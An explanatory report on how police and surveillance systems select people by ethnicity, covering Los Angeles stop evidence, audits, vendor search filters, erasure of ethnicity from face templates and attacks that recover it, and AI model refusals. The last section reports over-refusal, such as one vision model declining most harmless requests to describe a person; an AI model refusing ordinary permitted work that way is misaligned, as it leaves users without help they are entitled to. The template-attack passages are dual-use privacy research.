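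Much better evidence on how agents choose people to stop comes from a lawsuit over immigration raids in and around Los Angeles, in which the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained agents' messages and sworn testimony. The ACLU of Southern California's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes agents who drove past locations to count "possibles", and others who searched Google for nearby car washes, went to one and took away a Latino US citizen to verify his citizenship. In February 2026 an officer pulled over a man who was driving his son to football. The officer wrote in his report that he was looking for someone else, but the driver says the officer told him he looked like a "paisa", a derogatory word for someone from rural Mexico.

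The filing presents only the plaintiffs' case. The government had told the courts that its later operations were based on "intelligence" about particular places, and argued that it trains agents to follow the law. Matthews (2026) reports in *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California* that the judge found a "mountain of evidence" outweighed the training and, in October, temporarily barred such stops. The government has appealed. The Department of Homeland Security has said, when it comes to the app, that it will not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods".

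The court evidence concerns stops, and nobody has published records showing how many of the people stopped were also scanned. But if agents stop people because they look Latino and then scan them, most of the people scanned will be Latino, however the app works. Agents can also combine selection by appearance with selection by a proxy, such as location. Biometric Update reports that ICE uses mapping tools to find "target-rich" places, where undocumented immigrants are statistically likely to be, and then scans faces and licence plates there.

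More officers may soon make these choices. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE plans to give a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand agencies. After each scan, an earlier app for local police told officers either to contact ICE to detain the person or to let them go.

### Why deleting the ethnicity field fails

A phone app that only matches faces has no ethnicity field to delete. In its *Policy on law enforcement processing under Part 3 Data Protection Act 2018*, Gwent Police marked biometric data as a kind of sensitive data that its face scans involve, but left the row for racial or ethnic origin blank. That may well be accurate for the software, but it leaves out that the officer can see a person's apparent ethnicity before taking the photograph.

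Deleting a proxy helps more, but the remaining proxies can still partly select for the group. If the police in the example above stopped using the rental car feature, the other two features would select 210 of the group's cars and 600 others. The group's share of selected cars would fall from 74 to 26 per cent, which is still more than five times its share of the traffic. The number of its members' cars selected would rise from 84 to 210, because the looser rule selects more cars of every kind.

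### Records of every scan

Detecting selection by officers requires records of whom they choose and why. A useful record would give the place, the officer, the reason for the scan, the result and what happened next. Officers should write down the reason before they see the result, so that they cannot use a match to justify the scan afterwards. The records must also include scans without a match, because these contain most of the evidence about people whom officers chose for no good reason.

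Amnesty International recommends a similar form for every police stop, with a copy for the person stopped. In a Spanish pilot project, the number of stops fell from 958 to 396 a month, while the share that detected a crime rose from 6 to 17 per cent. The police therefore detected slightly more crimes (about 67 a month instead of 57) with fewer than half the stops. The pilot is evidence that recording stops does not make the police less effective, although it does not prove that the forms alone caused the improvement.

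Written reasons also give outsiders something to check. In the Los Angeles case, officers who stopped a passenger outside a mobile home park in April 2026 claimed to be looking for a particular person. Their own report showed that this person was more than 20 years younger than the passenger, and it listed the address only as the whole park, which has nearly 100 plots.

However, paperwork does not necessarily change what officers do. A Border Patrol supervisor said under oath that, apart from documentation, he could name nothing that agents did differently after the court's first order in 2025. The plaintiffs asked for documentation requirements to enforce a ban on ethnic stops, which is a more realistic use.

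The records need to include ethnicity, which conflicts with deleting it everywhere. Dutch law generally prohibits the police from recording ethnic origin, so nobody could measure how often the Roermond project led officers to stop Roma. The South Wales disparity became public only because the force had ethnicity data on the people it scanned. Police forces can limit the danger of holding this data by keeping it out of the system that officers search, and publishing only anonymised totals, as CERD recommends.

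South Wales Police said that it never retains pictures taken with its mobile facial recognition app, according to UKAuthority's *Police in South Wales to use mobile facial recognition app*. This protects the people scanned, but it leaves auditors with no photographs to check, so they depend on what officers wrote down.

### Outcome audits

An outcome audit compares what happened to people from different groups after the police selected them. Suppose officers scan 100 people from a minority and find that 10 are wanted, then scan 100 other people and find that 20 are. The difference suggests that officers needed less reason to scan someone from the minority. In South Wales, police made arrests after 48 per cent of matches and took no further action after a third, but these figures combine all ethnic groups, so they do not show whether outcomes differed between groups.

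The comparison can also hide bias. If the police have arrested members of one group too often, the custody database will hold more of their photographs, and scans of people in that group will find a match more easily. An auditor should therefore check whether the officer's stated reason was correct, as well as whether the app found a name.

Proxy rules need a further test, because auditors who check only the hits cannot tell whom the rule did not select. They can run the rule on a representative sample of cars or applications and compare the ethnic make-up of those it selects with that of the whole sample. The police in Roermond appear to have evaluated only the cars that produced a hit. They could not find out whether thieves who did not fit the profile were passing unnoticed, and every arrest of someone who did fit would have seemed to confirm the profile.

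Auditors also need to check whether police scan one ethnic group far too often. The UK data protection regulator (ICO, 2025) audited face recognition at South Wales Police and Gwent Police and gave feedback on the phone app's pilot. Its stated aim was to make sure that forces govern the technology properly and use personal information lawfully, but a force could do both and still scan one ethnic group far too often.

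### Limits on who may be scanned

Records and audits reveal a pattern after officers have scanned people, while a limit on who may be scanned can prevent some of those scans. For instance, a force could forbid scans of bystanders and require officers to have a specific reason to identify someone before they take out the phone. Mobile Fortify's rules do neither, since its privacy analysis covers the "associates" of a person agents encounter.

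Such limits reduce the number of scans more reliably than they correct officers' choice of whom to scan. South Wales restricts its app to people who cannot or will not identify themselves. Officers there made only 271 scans in a year, but the disparity was still large. An officer can still stop someone because of their appearance, ask for their name, and scan them if they refuse to give it. The limit therefore has to cover the stop as well as the scan. In the Netherlands, Amnesty International asked parliament to allow traffic stops only for a specific road safety reason, which would have removed the power that officers used to follow up hits in Roermond.

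## Removing ethnicity from a system's outputs and stored data

Suppliers can also change the software. The simplest change is to stop showing customers ethnicity labels. Suppliers can keep these labels out of a network's training data, or try to erase ethnicity from the templates that a face recognition system stores.

### Withdrawn labels

Hikvision told the Danish newspaper Politiken that an update to the firmware, or built-in software, of its Uyghur-detecting camera had removed the "recognition function", IPVM reports. Cameras that don't receive the update keep the function. The product page had been online for seven months, so customers had time to buy the camera.

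A supplier can also drop the name of an ethnic group but keep a broader label. In July 2023 IPVM reported that Dahua was selling cameras with "skin color analytics" in Germany, France and the Netherlands. A Dahua developer guide listed the possible values as "yellow", "black" and "white", and Voice of America confirmed this on the company's Chinese website, according to The Standard's *Chinese surveillance firm selling cameras with 'skin color analytics'*. Dahua replied that the platform was consistent with its commitment not to target "any single racial, ethnic, or national group" and called general categories of skin colour a "basic feature", according to NDTV's *China's Surveillance Cams That Can Detect Skin Color Raise Rights Concerns*.

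That commitment rules out an alert for Uyghurs but still allows a filter for Black people. Skin colour helps little in finding Uyghurs in China, but it would work much better for finding members of several minorities in a mostly white European city.

Removing an ethnicity label works best against customers who have no other way to get one. A shop manager whose software has no race filter will probably not build one, but a police force can export the footage and run it through another company's classifier or an open-weight model, because removing the label does not change the footage.

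### Blocked search terms

Suppliers of typed video search block words, because there is no menu from which to remove ethnicity. The American camera company Verkada blocks terms about a person's race, ethnicity or nationality, according to SecurityInfoWatch, and lets each customer's administrators review a log of past searches. Verkada says its search builds on a publicly available model trained on internet data, and that the software processes footage before anyone searches it.

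The block acts only on the words a user types. The underlying model can still connect faces with words for ethnic groups, and the processed footage still reflects each passer-by's appearance. Whoever controls the software could remove the block without retraining the model.

According to a copy of Verkada's *AI-Powered Search Moderation Policy and FAQ* on another website, the software compares each query with a list of banned words and phrases, and OpenAI's moderation service checks it for harmful content. The policy also bans searches about religious beliefs. But Verkada says it has tried not to make the block "overly restrictive". Any supplier faces difficulty in deciding what to block, because the same search for a headscarf could come from someone looking for a missing relative or from someone looking for Muslims.

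Flock seems to block less. Thomas (2026), writing for the company in *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program*, says that searches for racial slurs, antisemitic slurs and people's names return no results. Searches that might affect rights such as freedom of religion trigger a warning, and if the user continues, the search goes to a superior for review. Thomas also lists "Star of David" and "Japanese flag" as searches that should return nothing, so it is unclear when the software blocks a search and when it only warns. Thomas does not mention a ban on ordinary words for race.

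Flock denies that anyone can search by race or ethnicity, according to Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise*. But the data that 404 Media reviewed included a police search that began "white woman wearing grey shirt".

Search logs can reveal misuse that a filter misses, if someone reads them. American police have entered terms for Roma people, including slurs, as reasons for searches in Flock's system. The digital rights group EFF found that these searches ran through the systems of thousands of police departments, apparently without any agency flagging them. Logs also don't protect against misuse when the administrator who reviews them ordered the search.

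Typed search can also bring back a function that a supplier has withdrawn. Hikvision now sells a search box that accepts descriptions of up to 64 characters, so the company would have to block the word "Uyghurs" there as well as delete it from a menu. Customers who run their own model can avoid such blocks. The civil liberties group ACLU of Florida expects more models to run locally, without a connection to a large company's servers.

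### Training without ethnicity labels

Face recognition networks can encode ethnicity even when they are trained without ethnicity labels, as most are. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested a network trained only to tell individuals apart. A person's ethnic group, out of four, could be predicted from the network's embeddings with 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

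Face recognition models are trained to use features that stay the same when the light or the person's expression changes but differ from one person to the next. Some of these features, such as the shape of the nose, also correlate with ancestry.

Face recognition systems tend to give two strangers a higher similarity score if they share a gender or race, according to *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021). The highest scores between strangers come mostly from such pairs, so the systems are more likely to mistake them for the same person. Research cited in the paper found that commercial iris scanners do not show this effect. It suggests that face recognition could also rely on features unrelated to gender or race, with somewhat lower accuracy.

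Leaving a minority's faces out of the training data would not help much either. The network would still compute features such as face shape for members of that minority. It would probably also confuse them with each other more often, because it had never learned to tell them apart, and more of them could then be falsely accused.

Withholding labels does create one small obstacle, because anyone who wants to read ethnicity from embeddings has to get some labelled faces elsewhere.

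Most methods for erasing ethnicity from face data have to learn from faces labelled by ethnicity. In *Unsupervised Enhancement of Soft-biometric Privacy with Negative Face Recognition* (2020), Terhörst, Huber and colleagues object that privacy tools are supposed to prevent the collection of such labels, and they propose a method that needs none. For each number in a face embedding, the method divides the range of values into bins and stores a randomly chosen bin that the person's value does not fall into. According to figures that Osorio-Roig and colleagues collected, this reduced the accuracy of ethnicity predictions on one dataset only from 89 per cent to roughly 75 per cent.

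### How researchers measure erasure

A face recognition system compares two templates and accepts them as a match if their similarity exceeds a threshold. The true match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that the system accepts, and the false match rate is the share it accepts when the images show different people. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so researchers usually fix the false match rate, for instance at 1 in 1,000, and report the true match rate at the corresponding threshold.

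Attribute leakage is how well an attacker can predict a trait from data that is not supposed to reveal it. To measure it, Öztürk and colleagues train four kinds of classifier on labelled templates and test them on people who are not in the training data. They report the highest balanced accuracy, the share of each group labelled correctly, averaged over the groups. Guessing gives 25 per cent for four ethnic groups and 50 per cent for gender. They count leakage of up to 27.5 per cent for ethnicity and 52.5 per cent for gender as close to chance.

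The methods below change embeddings after the network has produced them. An operator could retrain the network instead, but would then have to enrol everyone again.

### Linear erasure

A linear classifier multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight and adds up the results. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains such a classifier to predict ethnicity, then removes the part of every embedding that affects the classifier's total. With two groups, if x is the embedding and w is the list of weights, the new embedding is:

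x − (w·x / w·w) w

Here w·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. After this change, the classifier's total is the same for everyone. INLP then trains a new classifier on the changed embeddings and repeats the process.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses a single calculation to make the average embedding the same for every ethnic group while changing the embeddings as little as possible. A linear classifier then has no difference in averages to use to predict ethnicity.

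Other classifiers can use different patterns. Suppose one number in the embedding is always 0 for members of group A, while for members of group B it is −1 half the time and +1 the other half. The average is 0 in both groups, so LEACE would not change this number, but a classifier that uses its distance from 0 can separate the groups perfectly.

Face embeddings contain a lot of information about gender and ethnicity that linear erasure does not remove. In tests by Öztürk and colleagues, the linear method LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 65.1 to 48.0 per cent, which is no better than guessing, but a neural network's accuracy barely changed, from 95.8 to 96.0 per cent. For ethnicity, the best classifier scored 90.0 per cent without erasure, 89.5 per cent after LEACE and 88.4 per cent after INLP, another linear method. Linear erasure therefore does almost nothing to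 protect face templates from anyone who can train a small neural network.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is meant to defeat stronger classifiers. Developers alternate between training two components. The first, called the adversary, is a classifier that learns to predict ethnicity from the altered templates. The second alters the templates to make the adversary fail. Training also penalises the second component for losing the information needed to recognise people.

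Even when the adversary fails, the altered templates may still contain the information in a form that it does not detect. Öztürk and colleagues built a version of their method in which the adversary's accuracy on gender was at most 51.8 per cent, but a classifier they trained afterwards on the same templates scored at least 62.2 per cent. If a newly trained classifier also fails, a better one may still recover the information.

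A low leakage figure means little without the true match rate, because leakage also falls when the templates become useless. If all templates are nearly identical, nobody can use them to predict ethnicity or to recognise anyone. This happened to an earlier method, DVPF, at its strongest privacy setting. The average similarity was 0.995 both for two images of the same person and for images of two different people, and the true match rate was below 0.1 per cent.

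Published results can be hard to reproduce too. The SensitiveNets paper reported that its method, also adversarial, cut the accuracy of ethnicity predictions from 98.8 to 53.5 per cent. Öztürk and colleagues had to rebuild the method because its code is not public. They measured a leakage of 85.7 per cent when they followed the paper's text and 49.3 per cent when they followed its diagram. They used different faces and classifiers from the original test, so this is not a direct check of the published result.

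### How TEMPER works

TEMPER (template entropy regularisation) combines adversarial training with a much smaller template. It works as follows:

1. An existing recognition network turns a face into an embedding of 512 numbers, x.
2. A linear map reduces x to k numbers by calculating Wx + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. The best results came with k between 22 and 128. Scaled to length 1, the k numbers are the new template, r. At the start of training, W keeps the k directions in which the training embeddings vary most, a standard technique called principal component analysis.
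3. An auxiliary classifier, which is the adversary, learns to predict ethnicity from the new templates. It also trains on templates from earlier rounds, so that the map cannot defeat it simply by returning to an earlier solution.
4. The training process adjusts the map to make the classifier as uncertain as possible.
5. A relational term penalises the map if two images of the same person become more or less similar than they were before.

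Steps 3 to 5 repeat many times. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ q log q

Here q is the probability the classifier gives a group, and Σ means the sum over the groups. If the classifier gives one of four groups a probability of 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the entropy is 0.17. The maximum is 1.39, when each group gets 25 per cent.

Making the classifier uncertain is safer than making it wrong, because consistently wrong answers still reveal ethnicity. If the classifier always labelled African faces as Asian and Asian faces as African, an attacker could recover the correct labels by swapping them.

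The relational term is the average of the following quantity over pairs of images of the same person:

(r·r′ − x·x′)²

The original embeddings are x and x′, and the new templates are r and r′. Each has length 1, so x·x′ and r·r′ measure similarity. If the map gave everyone the same template, r·r′ would be 1 for every pair. Two photographs of a person are rarely identical, so x·x′ is normally below 1 and the map would incur a penalty.

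During training, another network learns to reconstruct the original embedding from the template and a separate code for ethnicity, which improves the results slightly. Afterwards, an operator needs only W and b to convert a whole database of stored embeddings, without collecting new photographs.

### What TEMPER achieved

Öztürk and colleagues compared TEMPER with ten earlier methods and with two controls that shrink the embedding without using ethnicity labels. The four ethnic groups were African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. The table shows each method's highest true match rate within a given limit on ethnicity leakage, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Without erasure, the true match rate was 97.6 per cent and the leakage was 90.0 per cent.

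| | Leakage at most 27.5% | At most 30% | At most 40% | At most 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPER | 79.6% | 89.1% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| PE-MIU | – | 64.7% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| FaRM | – | 72.9% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Multi-IVE | 20.8% | 57.7% | 80.8% | 91.9% |
| Random choice of numbers (control) | 31.5% | 45.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% |

A dash means that no version of the method had leakage that low. For gender, with leakage of at most 52.5 per cent, TEMPER's true match rate was 82.4 per cent, compared with 76.7 per cent for the best earlier method.

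The best earlier method that met the strictest limit on ethnicity leakage had a true match rate of only 20.8 per cent. This comparison overstates TEMPER's lead, because PE-MIU had a true match rate of 64.7 per cent and just missed the limit, with leakage of 28.6 per cent. PE-MIU shuffles blocks of the embedding without erasing anything. Öztürk and colleagues found that an attacker could work out the order of larger blocks, which raised leakage almost to the level of unprotected embeddings.

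Reducing leakage from 90 to 40 per cent lowers TEMPER's true match rate by only 2.6 percentage points, but going from 40 to 27.5 per cent lowers it by another 15.4 points. At the strictest limit on leakage, 204 of every 1,000 comparisons between images of the same person would fail, up from 24 at 90 per cent leakage. The test images were difficult and included video frames, so the loss would be smaller with good photographs. On an easier set of portraits, accuracy fell from 99.8 to 96.2 per cent. But a system with stricter security would lose more, since the true match rate was only 67.0 per cent at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

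Most of the benefit comes from shrinking the template. Reducing it to its 22 main components cut ethnicity leakage to 35.1 per cent without any labels, and this accounted for more than 80 per cent of TEMPER's total reduction at that size. At the strictest limit, both controls did better than the best earlier method. In one comparison, the relational term raised the true match rate from 41.0 to 83.9 per cent.

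Erasure also brought the false match rates of the four groups closer together. This may appeal to operators who would not otherwise spend money on protecting ethnicity data.

The figures in the table assume that the attacker learned from a different collection of faces. Öztürk and colleagues also trained classifiers on half of the people in the test set and used them to attack the other half. None of the versions of TEMPER they tested this way stayed close to chance for ethnicity, although the best two leaked only 28.7 and 30.0 per cent. Leakage from another version rose from 36.2 to 53.4 per cent, more than from PE-MIU, FaRM or Multi-IVE. These results are probably more realistic, because somebody who steals a database may well have labelled faces from the same population.

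The test does not show that TEMPER would protect Uyghurs. They and Han Chinese could both count as Asian, and TEMPER was not trained to remove differences within that group from its templates. A developer could train it to do so, but would need labelled Uyghur faces, the same data needed to build a Uyghur detector.

### The limit on erasure

Öztürk and colleagues argue that complete erasure is impossible without some loss of accuracy. Their argument has four steps:

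1. Suppose a template always reveals whose face it came from.
2. Each person has one fixed ethnicity label, so anyone who knows who the person is can in principle know the label.
3. The template therefore determines the label.
4. Complete erasure would require the template and the label to be independent, meaning that the template does not change the probability of any label. With two or more groups, this contradicts step 3.

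The argument can also be written with entropy. Let C be the ethnicity label, R the template, and H(C | R) the uncertainty about the label that remains once the template is known. If the template identifies the person, H(C | R) = 0. If erasure is complete, H(C | R) = H(C), which is greater than 0 whenever there are at least two groups. A template that always identifies people therefore cannot be independent of ethnicity.

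The argument is sound, but it does not prove that an attacker can guess a stranger's ethnicity. A random customer number also identifies a person perfectly. Anyone who has the customer register can use the number to look up that person and perhaps find their ethnicity, but they can learn nothing from the number of someone who is not in the register. Öztürk and colleagues measure leakage only for people who are not in the attacker's data.

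A system can recognise people in new photographs only if similar faces get similar templates, so face templates are not like random numbers. Osorio-Roig and colleagues argued in 2021 that a protected system as accurate as the original must still give high scores to the pairs of images that the original scored highly. Some of these pairs show two strangers, who usually share a gender or race. They wrote that it would be surprising if identity did not overlap with such traits.

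### Attacks on protected templates

Osorio-Roig and colleagues then tested this reasoning on PE-MIU and on PFRNet, another protection method. Both were meant to hide gender. Standard classifiers did poorly on the protected templates, with average accuracies of 52 per cent for PE-MIU and 65 per cent for PFRNet in comparable tests. The new attack raised the averages to about 89 and 80 per cent. It required a working copy of the protection software and a fairly small set of labelled faces. They did not test ethnicity because most of the available software protected only gender, but the same weakness should in theory expose race.

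In *Reversing Deep Face Embeddings with Probable Privacy Protection*, Osorio-Roig, Gerlitz and colleagues (2023) reconstructed faces from templates protected by PE-MIU. When PE-MIU shuffled each template at random, a recognition system accepted between 0.08 and 39.5 per cent of the reconstructed faces as the original person, depending on the settings. It accepted about 98 per cent when all templates had the same simple shuffle.

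Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *FaceLinkGen*, attacked three methods that are supposed to let a company verify customers without seeing their faces. The attacker in the study was the company itself, which followed the system's rules and had no access to the methods' inner workings, but could use the protection software and analyse the templates that customers sent. Commercial face recognition services from Amazon and Face++ accepted between 75 and 99.6 per cent of the faces regenerated from these templates as the right person.

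Neither study of reconstructed faces measured ethnicity, and neither tested TEMPER. But a face that recognition systems accept as the same person will usually look like someone from the same ethnic group. Anyone who can rebuild the face could therefore run an ordinary ethnicity classifier on it.

Encryption can be a better defence against outsiders. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer compare templates while they remain encrypted. Osorio-Roig and colleagues say the 2021 attack would fail against it as long as the private key stays secret. Anyone with the key could decrypt the templates and infer ethnicity. An operator could also reduce the ethnic information in the templates before encrypting them, so that a thief who obtained the key as well would find little of it.

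### Theft, repurposing and the operator

Erasure is most useful when a database is stolen or put to a new use. Terhörst and colleagues call such reuse "function creep". For example, somebody might use templates collected for recognition to work out people's ethnicity.

Suppose an employer uses face recognition to open office doors, and years later the police demand the database to look for members of a minority. If the employer has already deleted the original photographs and embeddings, including any backups, and kept only well-protected templates, a classifier may predict ethnicity little better than chance. But if the records contain names, the police can try to infer ethnicity from those.

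Erasure does not protect people from an operator who wants to select by ethnicity, because the operator has the original images and can run a classifier on them. The operator also decides whether to install the erasure software. The police in Shanghai's Xuhui district wanted alerts from live cameras. Erasing ethnicity from their stored templates would not have prevented those alerts, because live cameras constantly produce new images.

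## What model refusals prevent and what they miss

A general AI model can answer questions about almost any picture or list of names, and it has no ethnicity label that its developer could delete. Developers instead train it to decline some requests and add filters around it. These refusals can protect people only if the operator uses a model that refuses and the request reveals something about its purpose.

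### How a model comes to refuse

To train a model to refuse harmful requests, developers start with a written policy. They collect requests that the policy forbids, along with harmless ones that look similar, and write or select good answers to both. Training on these examples adjusts the model's parameters to make similar answers more likely. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers many requests, a person or another model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety and testing report published with the model, says that models that reason before they answer can follow the company's "specific guidelines and model policies".

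Training a model to refuse such requests makes refusal more likely but does not guarantee it. The model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it may refuse a borderline request and then carry out the same request a minute later.

Filters are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. In ChatGPT's image tool, a monitor checks all text and pictures sent to the image generator and blocks the request if any of them violate OpenAI's policy. The monitor also checks the finished picture before the user sees it. For a newer version of the tool, OpenAI says it has moved from matching requests against a list of categories towards evaluating the real risk of harmful output.

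That approach works better for violent or sexual pictures than for ethnic selection. An ordinary portrait, or a one-word answer such as "Uyghur", is not harmful in itself, because the harm depends on how someone uses it.

### What the usage policies prohibit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers its Claude models, took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter.

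| | Inferring ethnicity | Surveillance | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans classifying people by personal traits or biometric data, including "inferring sensitive attributes" | Bans "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces"; police and intelligence uses need approval | Case by case, for approved partners |
| Anthropic | Bans use in "any biometric categorization system" that infers race | Bans tracking people without consent, including by facial recognition, and predictive policing | Aggregated or anonymised analysis, journalism and some other work; tailored contracts with some governments |
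| Google | Does not mention it | Bans content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" | Possible for scientific, educational, documentary or artistic reasons, or a substantial public benefit |

Anthropic's policy forbids inferring race, but only from biometric data. A name is not biometric data, so this rule would not cover a request to label the names on a voter list by ethnicity. Other rules partly fill this gap. The policy forbids promoting discrimination on the basis of ethnicity, religion or caste. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, which covers AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, forbids compiling personal information into profiles based on "protected attributes".

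OpenAI's general policy does not say which attributes are sensitive, but its *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* tells customers not to categorise people by biometric data to infer their race. It repeats an exception in the Act for some uses of lawfully acquired data, such as authorised law enforcement.

Google forbids using biometrics without "legally-required consent". A police force in a country whose law does not require consent would not break that rule, but it could still break the ban on tracking.

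Exceptions for government customers matter because governments ordered most of the ethnic selection documented so far. OpenAI can approve police and intelligence uses, but it requires approved customers to respect its limits on mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic can adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges that the contract and its safeguards adequately reduce the harm. When these customers use the models, people's protection depends on a contract that outsiders may never see.

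### What developers test

In its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, OpenAI reported testing for "ungrounded inferences" about people, which it defined as those "not justified by the information the user has provided". The final model refused every request for such inferences in OpenAI's test, according to Galileo's *GPT-4V Safety Study Uncovers Visual Jailbreaks and Privacy Dangers*. OpenAI later had outside testers check GPT-4o for both ungrounded inferences and bias.

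The idea of an ungrounded inference fits guesses about character or intelligence better than guesses about ethnicity, because a face or a name contains some evidence of ethnicity and models have become better at using it. A refusal based on a lack of evidence becomes harder to justify as accuracy improves. OpenAI's current ban on inferring sensitive attributes avoids this problem because it applies whether or not the inference is correct.

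Recent system cards describe broader tests. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra forbidden requests that combined text and images, and measured how often it responded safely. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page of benchmark results, lists six categories for the GPT-5 version of these tests: hate, extremism, illicit content, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content. A model could do well in all six and still label strangers by ethnicity.

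Anthropic tests how its models handle tracking and surveillance requests in conversations that run over several messages. This format is closer to how somebody would build an ethnic alert, since the purpose may emerge only after several reasonable questions. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model's safety performance was similar overall to Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but that Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in the conversation.

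### Refusing to describe a person

Two external audits from 2026 measured model refusals. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) showed six models ten AI-generated pictures of people from each of five groups. Each model answered ten questions about each picture, ten times per question, for a total of 1,000 answers per model for each group.

None of the questions mentioned ethnicity. Six asked about appearance or setting, such as "Describe this person", and four invited a judgement, such as what personality the person might have. The table shows how often the models refused.

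| Group shown | Phi-3.5-Vision | Qwen2-VL | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 64.7% | 50.8% | 0.4–1.8% |
| Hispanic | 60.5% | 41.4% | 0.6–2.0% |
| White | 58.3% | 36.6% | 0.5–2.2% |
| Black | 54.4% | 35.4% | 0.2–1.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 49.1% | 37.5% | 0.3–1.2% |

The other four models were LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2 and GPT-4o-mini. Liao and colleagues counted three kinds of response as refusals: an empty answer, a statement that the model could not or would not describe the person, and a general warning about judging by appearance that did not answer the question. Phi-3.5-Vision mostly declined outright, while Qwen2-VL mostly gave warnings.

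These rates measure how often a model refuses questions about people in general, not how often it would refuse to name someone's ethnicity. A high rate is not necessarily a sign of safety. For example, Phi-3.5-Vision refused more than half of a set of questions that were mostly about how people looked and where they were.

Models that rarely refuse can behave differently. LLaVA-NeXT rarely refused, and when shown pictures of Middle Eastern people, it inferred their cultural background from their appearance without being asked. InternVL2 refused even less often, but when asked about a Black person's positive qualities, it added that a picture cannot reveal personality.

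The differences between groups are less certain than the difference between models, because each group had only ten pictures and a few unusual ones could account for part of the gap. But Liao and colleagues also found a gap with real photographs from FairFace, again ten per group, and with both types of question. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

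### Refusing to edit a face

Datta and colleagues tested newer models on a different task. They took 1,002 AI-generated faces and asked for eight edits of each, one for every combination of four racial labels (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) with "gay" or "straight". This gave 8,016 requests per model.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused five of the requests. OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini refused 1,896, or 24 per cent, and its rate ranged from 17 to 30 per cent across the three collections of faces. Datta and colleagues counted a request as refused only after five tries. The OpenAI model sometimes accepted a request it had just refused, so its refusal rate on the first try was probably higher, and its refusals are a much weaker safeguard than the average rate suggests.

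The OpenAI model refused requests containing the word "gay" more often than those containing "straight", and requests with Asian or Hispanic labels more often than those with Black or White labels. Every request named both a race and a sexual orientation, so the results do not show how often either model would refuse an edit based on race alone. On a smaller set of 100 real photographs, Gemini refused 2.75 per cent of requests and the OpenAI model refused 21.25 per cent.

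Both companies' models were much stricter about inference. In a test with 150 of the faces, they consistently refused to say whether the person pictured was gay. When asked which of two people was more likely to be gay, they refused more than 90 per cent of the time. The test did not cover ethnicity, so it does not show that the models would be as strict about inferring it.

The edits show that a model that refuses to name a group has still learned to associate certain features with it. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier that could tell the "gay" edits from the "straight" ones with 83 to 88 per cent accuracy, and Hispanic edits from White ones with 99.8 per cent accuracy. In a later writing task that did not mention ethnicity, the models' descriptions of the edited faces still varied with the racial label.

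Refusal rates depended heavily on wording. In one version of a test about criminal records, OpenAI's model refused 79 per cent of requests to make a face look like a Black person with a record, compared with 17 per cent for a Black person without one. With the final wording, both companies' models carried out more than 97 per cent of such requests.

The main tests ended in January 2026, and an informal check in August gave similar results. In March, however, the web version of OpenAI's tool refused edits that named protected identities, while Gemini's web version still made them. The OpenAI results in the main tests came from a model that software developers can use directly. OpenAI may apply stricter checks in its consumer product, and if so, refusals there would be weak evidence of what a business customer can do.

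### When researchers ask for ethnic labels

Better evidence on ethnic labels comes from researchers who needed them for their work. Mucher and colleagues used models to label faces, and Dasanaike used them to label names. Neither project could have worked if the models had refused most of the time.

When Narayan and colleagues tested models on faces, OpenAI's GPT-4o often declined to answer questions about race, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro must have answered most of them to score as well as it did. The researchers decided against filling in missing answers with random choices, partly because this would be misleading when content moderation had stopped a model from responding.

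These researchers had legitimate aims, but a model would probably have given the same labels to someone with worse aims. A company's models therefore won't necessarily refuse to infer sensitive attributes, even if its written policy bans it.

### One request at a time

A model receives the text and images in a conversation, but these usually don't show how its answer will be used. Someone checking an image generator for racial bias and someone building a police alert could send the same face with the same question. The model infers the person's ethnicity, but other people or software apply the selection rule and act against the person.

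OpenAI tests Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which "no single message reveals a user's potentially harmful intent", so the model has to judge the conversation as a whole. That skill is less useful when software sends thousands of faces as separate requests, because each request may come without any conversation history.

The company can look at wider patterns than the model can. OpenAI has a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations, which it used in tests on self-harm and violence. A similar system could flag an account that asks for the ethnicity of 100,000 faces. It would also flag honest researchers, since Mucher and colleagues submitted tens of thousands of portraits. A high volume of requests is a reason to ask the customer questions, but it doesn't show what the requests are for.

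Much of the work behind a system of persecution also looks like ordinary software development or office work. The police app in Xinjiang relied on forms, task lists and searches by identity card number, which programmers might build for a delivery company or a hospital. Officials need someone to merge databases, correct the spelling of names and translate manuals. A model that refused all such work would be useless to most of its customers.

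Proxies make the purpose even harder to see. The police in Roermond probably scored cars by their route, age and licence plate, and such rules can be written without mentioning ethnicity. A model asked to program them might treat the request as a normal crime prevention project.

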